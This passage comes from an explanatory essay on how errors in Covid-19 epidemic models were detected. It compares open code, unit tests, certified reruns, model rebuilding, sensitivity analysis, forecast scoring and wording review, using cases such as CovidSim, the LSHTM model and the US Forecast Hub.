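Other papers are mixed evidence on whether journals favoured one side. Flaxman's paper was publicly described in April 2020 and published in *Nature* in June, while Wood's took more than ten months to be accepted. This difference supports Wood's view, though a prominent journal will rush a topical paper. Knock's paper, which supported the lockdown, took seven months from report to journal. *PLOS One* published Wood and Wit's reply disputing it on 22 September 2021, about six months after they submitted it on 15 March. *Nature* also published the Swedish group's criticism of Flaxman's paper within the year.

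The delay did not keep Wood's result from the government. In *Simon Wood* (2025), a Royal Statistical Society interview, he said that people on SAGE knew of the work in early May 2020. It still lacked the peer-reviewed label, and it is hard to say how much difference that would have made. He told Skuse that he had also tried *The Guardian*, *The Times* and the BBC very early on without success, though *The Spectator* later ran several of his articles.

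When the Covid-19 Inquiry adopted the figure of 23,000 deaths in November 2025, it could not have relied on peer review to settle whether infections were still rising before the first lockdown. Knock's paper and Wood and Wit's contradict each other on that question, and both had been in peer-reviewed journals for more than four years.

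## Which checks found the errors

Outsiders caught most of the errors in pandemic models, usually after ministers had acted, while journal referees caught few. The outsiders ran published code, rebuilt models, compared forecasts with what happened, or read a single sentence closely. These checks differ in how much work they take and which errors they can detect.

### Publishing the code

When a team puts its code on a site such as GitHub, anyone can run it and report faults on a public list. Uploading the code takes little effort, but answering the reports takes time, and Imperial College London told CovidSim users that it had no time to spare to support them. Publishing the code still exposed CovidSim's saved-network bug and the typing mistake in the *Science* paper on the virus's origins.

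Both programs had motivated critics, but most code does not. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify computational research, examined 48 reviews of 16 submissions that came with code. Two reviewers mentioned the code, and only to express appreciation for the effort. The sample is small and covers a narrow range of topics, but the finding is consistent with other evidence that referees rarely open the code.

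### Unit tests

Unit tests compare the output of a small piece of code with an answer the programmer already knows. Programmers keep the tests with the code and rerun them after every change. When they find a bug, they add a test for it so that it can't return unnoticed.

Epidemic models are harder to test because chance decides who infects whom. Lucas and colleagues show how to do it, using a seven-line program that simulates three competing strains. One method is to test a case where chance makes no difference. If there is only one strain, everybody must still have it after a round of infections.

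Another check is to list every possible result. In a population of two, each person draws an infector at random, and may draw themselves. There are four possible results, but the faulty program could produce only two of them because it never picked the same infector twice.

| Who infects person 1 | Who infects person 2 | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Person 1 | 25% | Never |
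| Person 2 | Person 2 | 25% | Never |
| Person 1 | Person 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Person 2 | Person 1 | 25% | 50% |

The test draws infectors 300 times and checks that all four results appear. The faulty program fails every time. A correct program would miss one of the four by chance with a probability of about 4 × 0.75³⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁷. Weaker tests are easy to write but much less useful. For example, the faulty program passes a test that only checks whether everyone carries one of the three strains.

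The main drawback of unit tests is that programmers have to write the program as short functions that each do one job. Doing this would have meant taking CovidSim apart, but it is much easier in a new program. In *OpenABM-Covid19*, Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2021) describe a simulation that they built with a testing framework during the pandemic. But unit tests can't correct a modeller's mistaken assumptions. If a modeller assumes that 30% of hospital patients will need critical care, a test can check that the program uses 30%, but not that 30% is correct.

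### Certified reruns

A CODECHECK certificate, such as the one for Report 9, lists the tables and figures that an outsider reproduced by rerunning the code. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes 25 such reruns and proposes that journals make them part of peer review. According to *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen’s Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* (Laird, 2020), the Mozilla foundation helped pay for the scheme.

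Rerunning a model's code can be quick. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) released a paper on its British model on 1 April 2020. Eight days later, Eglen (2020) reported in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008* that he had reproduced the paper's figures and tables. He called the work mostly straightforward, apart from several days of computing. *covid uk*, the guide to the model's code, gives 6 to 16 hours on a laptop for each of seven sets of runs, so one laptop would need two to five days.

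Rerunning a model's code does not reveal wrong assumptions, because the rerun repeats them. Five days after *Nature* published the paper on European lockdowns, Eglen reported in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (2020) that the team's scripts had regenerated its main findings in several hours. The paper's estimate that lockdown cut transmission by 81% still depended on the assumption that R could change only on the dates of government measures.

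Imperial claimed more for its code check than a rerun can show. In *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck*, Scheuber and van Elsland wrote that a certificate for Report 23, a study of the epidemic in American states, confirmed the code's "reproducibility and quality". In the statement they quoted, Eglen said only that the key findings were reproducible, the code worked as expected and his rerun gave "qualitatively similar results". Report 23 had warned in late May that the American death toll, then 100,000, might double by August. It stood at about 150,000 at the end of July, and rerunning the code could not have revealed that difference in advance.

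### Rebuilding the LSHTM model

Rewriting the model from its description tests much more. The best example is the LSHTM model that Eglen had certified. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) used it to project 350,000 deaths in the UK without controls (range 170,000 to 480,000), and found that only periods of lockdown would bring R near or below 1. The model, a relative of the SEIR equations, divides people in 186 counties into five-year age bands and counts how many are in each state of infection.

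A small group of other researchers tried to reproduce the LSHTM model's results with an individual-based simulation. If two programs that different agree, the result probably doesn't come from a bug or from the modelling technique. The group simulated only Rutland, a county of 39,697 people, which was enough for a comparison because nobody in the LSHTM model carries the virus across a county boundary. They took 50 values of R0 from the LSHTM model and ran their own program 100 times for each.

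The first comparison failed badly because no epidemic started in some runs of the LSHTM program. The group traced this to a bug in how the program placed the first infections. The scenarios with interventions did not use the same schedule of first infections as the scenario without them. This probably made the interventions look more effective, since a county where the epidemic never starts looks like one where the measures worked. The published results were averages over 200 runs, which presumably hid the failures. When the group reported the bug, the LSHTM team replied that they already knew of it and planned to publish a correction.

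After the fix, the two programs gave very similar numbers of cases and deaths and similar peak dates, but the original program's results fell outside the new program's 95% range more often than they should have.

The group had downloaded the code on 27 May, six days before the journal published the paper. In it, Davies and colleagues cited Eglen's certificate as verifying that their results were reproducible. It is unclear whether the version Eglen ran in April already had the bug. It would have passed either way, because a rerun checks whether the code produces the same results, even if those results include failed epidemics.

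Rebuilding models also revealed their assumptions. The LSHTM model started every county with the same number of infections, regardless of population. The West Midlands has 2.9 million people, 73 times as many as Rutland, so its epidemic needs about six more doublings to infect the same share of people. If infections double every four days, its epidemic peaks about 25 days later than Rutland's. Because counties peak at different times, the national peak is lower than if they rose together, and the national peak determines how many hospital beds a country needs.

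The group's program also needed a death rate for hospital patients. Dividing the original's fatality rate by its hospital admission rate gave 12.4% for every age group, so a 25-year-old patient was as likely to die as an 85-year-old. Lacking better data, the group followed the original's specification and used that rate for both intensive care and ordinary wards, though they thought this was unlikely to be true. Streicher and colleagues put the share of patients who died in English hospitals in the first wave at 43%. If that is right, the model implied about three and a half times as many hospital patients per death as England had. The agreement between the two programs is no evidence that the rate was correct, since both used the same number.

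The group had hoped to work from the paper alone, but they needed the published code to learn, for example, how the LSHTM team had converted data from one set of age bands to another. Rebuilding a model therefore works best when its code is open. Rebuilding also reveals more when the second team changes an assumption instead of copying it, as Wood and Wit did with Knock's model.

### Varying the inputs

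Sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes an input and runs the model again, does not require a second program. It takes a lot of computing for a large simulation, and the study that found CovidSim's output two to three times as uncertain as its inputs needed thousands of runs. A simple calculation, such as Whitty's projection for London's intensive-care beds, can be rerun with almost no computing.

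Sensitivity analysis tests only the values the modeller tries, and Report 9's range for R0 may not have included the true value. It also misses faults in a model's structure unless someone varies the structure, as the Swedish group did with Flaxman's model.

### Scoring forecasts: the US Forecast Hub

A forecast can be scored without anyone seeing the code behind it. In early April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams submitted forecasts of deaths, cases and hospital admissions. The Hub combined them into a single forecast, which the CDC published. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, 110 models had contributed over 92 million predictions by May 2022.

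The Hub scored ranges as well as central estimates. For a range from l to u that should contain the true value y with a probability of 1 − α, the standard penalty is:

$$\text{score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. Suppose one team gives a 95% range of 100 to 200 deaths and another gives 140 to 160. If 150 people die, the first team scores 100 and the second scores 20, so the narrower range does better. If 190 die, the first team still scores 100, but the second scores 20 + 40 × 30, or 1,220. The Hub's measure is a weighted average of the scores for several such ranges and the error of the central estimate.

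Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021, looking one to four weeks ahead. They compared each model with a baseline that simply expects next week's deaths to equal last week's. These are some of the results:

| Model | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
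|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 (worst) | 3.17 | 87% |

Nine of the 26 individual models did no better than the baseline. The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat it in every state and territory. It was only slightly better than the best single model, but nobody in April 2020 could have known which model that would be. The combined forecast was rarely the most accurate for a given state and week, but it did well overall because it rarely had large errors.

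As with SPI-M-O's consensus, combining forecasts could not remove errors that the teams shared. Most models, and the combined forecast, predicted too few deaths while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Hospitals most need forecasts during waves, but in waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the combined forecast's 95% range. Errors were also about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead, and three to four times as large at 20 weeks for the two teams that forecast that far.

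Scoring forecasts against outcomes shows when a forecast was wrong, whether because of a bug, a bad input or a bad model structure, but it doesn't identify the fault. It can only be done after the event, and it can't test counterfactuals or scenarios whose conditions never held. According to Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, SPI-M-O also compared its modelling with outcomes afterwards.

### Reading the published wording

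The Office for Statistics Regulation needed only a letter and one question to Neil Ferguson to challenge the Covid-19 Inquiry's phrase "has established". This was probably the easiest check of all, and it revealed that the model had changed the timing of the voluntary measures as well as lockdown. Rerunning or rebuilding the model would not have exposed the problem with the Inquiry's description, though a review of wording could not show whether the figure was right.

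### Which check fits which error

In the table, "found" means the check exposed the error. "Would have" means the check very probably would have exposed it if someone had used it in time, and "passed" means someone used the check and the error got through.

| Error | Open code | Unit tests | Certified rerun | Rebuilding | Varying inputs or structure | Scoring | Wording review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
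| CovidSim's saved-network bug | Found | Would have | – | – | – | – | – |
| LSHTM's first infections | – | Would have | – | Found | – | – | – |
| Coding errors in the origins paper | Found | Would have | – | Would have | – | – | – |
| Stockholm's 999 hidden infections | – | – | – | – | – | – | Would have |
| Report 9's toll without its condition | – | – | Passed | – | – | – | Would have |
| Doubling time of five to seven days | – | – | – | – | – | Would have | – |
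| IHME's bell curve and narrow ranges | – | – | – | – | – | Found | – |
| Lockdown's 81% in Europe | – | – | Passed | Found | Found | – | – |
| Fixed turning points in Knock's model | – | – | – | Found | Would have | – | – |
| Omicron deaths, December 2021 | – | – | – | – | – | Found | – |
| "Has established" | – | – | – | – | – | – | Found |

Certified reruns found none of these errors. Two of the most basic ones, the Stockholm ratio and the slow doubling time, were found without any formal check.

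### Objections to more checking

Publishing a model's code invites hostile misreading, as the anonymous review of CovidSim showed. Scheuber and van Elsland complained of inaccurate articles in "blogs and newspapers". *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, the 2021 guidelines known as EPIFORGE, accepts possible misuse by people who don't understand a model as a valid reason for withholding its code. But hostile readers do read the code, which friendly readers seldom do, and withholding CovidSim's code had also bred suspicion. Commenters could separate the real faults from the misreadings only because the cleaned-up version was public.

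The objection about time is stronger. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues quote Whitty's view that a paper that is 80% right before a decision is worth ten that are 95% right afterwards. That justifies acting on unchecked results in the third week of March 2020. It is a poor reason for still doing so over the following year, when Britain imposed two more lockdowns, and it hardly applies to estimates of what past lockdowns had achieved, which had no such deadline.

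University groups often have nobody to do the checking. Lucas and colleagues note that epidemic modellers rarely train as programmers, which some observers blame on a lack of funding. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues add that credit goes to the first team to publish a result and seldom to those who verify it. Checking somebody else's work can also be slow. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes an attempt to reproduce seven physics papers, in which researchers spent up to 40 hours on each and reproduced each only in part. At that rate, one person could work through ten influential epidemic models in about ten weeks. A government that relies on the models could afford that, but a research group without funding for it might not.

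### What journals and governments have adopted

The American government adopted scoring early, through the CDC's part in the Hub from April 2020. South Africa's modelling consortium later published short-term forecasts. The CODECHECK scheme has continued, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites its certificate number 22 for 2025. In February 2026 the Covid-19 Inquiry promised stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries.

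Rules on sharing code and data are more common than checks of what is shared. Under the EPIFORGE guidelines, forecasters should publish their code or explain why they can't. According to Pokutnaya and colleagues, researchers applying to the US National Institutes of Health have had to include a data-sharing plan since 25 January 2023. Journals vary widely, and *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) lists some that require code, some that inspect it for completeness and some that try to run it during review.

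Running a paper's code can reveal errors. When the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* checked the code for 24 papers, only four ran easily without error, and 58% gave results that differed from those in the paper. *Management Science* has required authors to provide data and code since 2019. Researchers later tried to reproduce nearly 500 of its articles, and fully or largely reproduced 95% of those with available data and 68% overall. Most of these articles were not simulations, which are harder to rerun.

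Journal rules about code seem to have much less effect when nobody enforces them. Henderson and colleagues found no statistically significant link between whether a journal required a statement about code and whether its authors shared their code, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.
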